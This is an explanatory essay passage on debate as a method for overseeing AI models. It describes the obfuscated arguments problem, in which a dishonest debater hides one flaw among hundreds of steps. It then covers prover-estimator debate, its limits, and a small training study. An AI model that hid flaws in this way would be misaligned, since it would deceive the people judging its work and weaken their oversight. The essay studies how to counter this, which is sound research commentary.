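The official still needs a third verdict, such as "not shown", because neither side has established its answer. Model B should get a smaller reward for that verdict than for finding a crack in a girder. Draws did not help in the mathematics experiment, but a mathematical answer is either right or wrong, while the evidence about a bridge may be insufficient to decide.

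### Flaws that nobody can find

Suppose model A answers with a 400-page structural analysis containing 200 calculations. Model B suspects that one of them is wrong but can't tell which. Under the rules above, it can't make a proper charge, because it can't quote the faulty words or describe a specific gap. Without the rules, it could object that the analysis is too complicated to trust, but the same objection would apply to an honest analysis of that length.

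This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks a claim into many parts and hides the flaw in one that is easy to write and very hard to refute. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) explains how prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, is meant to address this problem. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. A second model, the estimator, gives each of them a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it rates as least accurate and splits that claim further. This repeats until they reach a claim simple enough for somebody to check.

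The estimator therefore only has to give honest probabilities, and it can give the whole analysis a low one without identifying a faulty step. If it gives each of the 200 calculations a 99.5% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The same example shows a limit of the method. If the estimator had given each calculation a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all were correct would have been 82%. Hardly anyone can reliably tell 99.5% from 99.9%. The theory's guarantees don't cover a chain of 200 calculations that all have to be right, because they require stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts make little difference to the conclusion.

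Guan and Hou tried to train language models to use the method on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover hardly changed its behaviour, and its smaller claims often had little to do with the larger ones. Guan and Hou say these results don't refute the method. They blame a mismatch between the method's incentives and what training can teach, as well as the size of the models. The role of the mismatch is hard to establish from their experiment because it used only models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They also didn't test any arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it remains unknown whether the method would catch one.

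The official has a more practical option, which is to test the bridge directly. A load test doesn't depend on any of the 200 calculations, so the official can ask for one without knowing which of them might be wrong.
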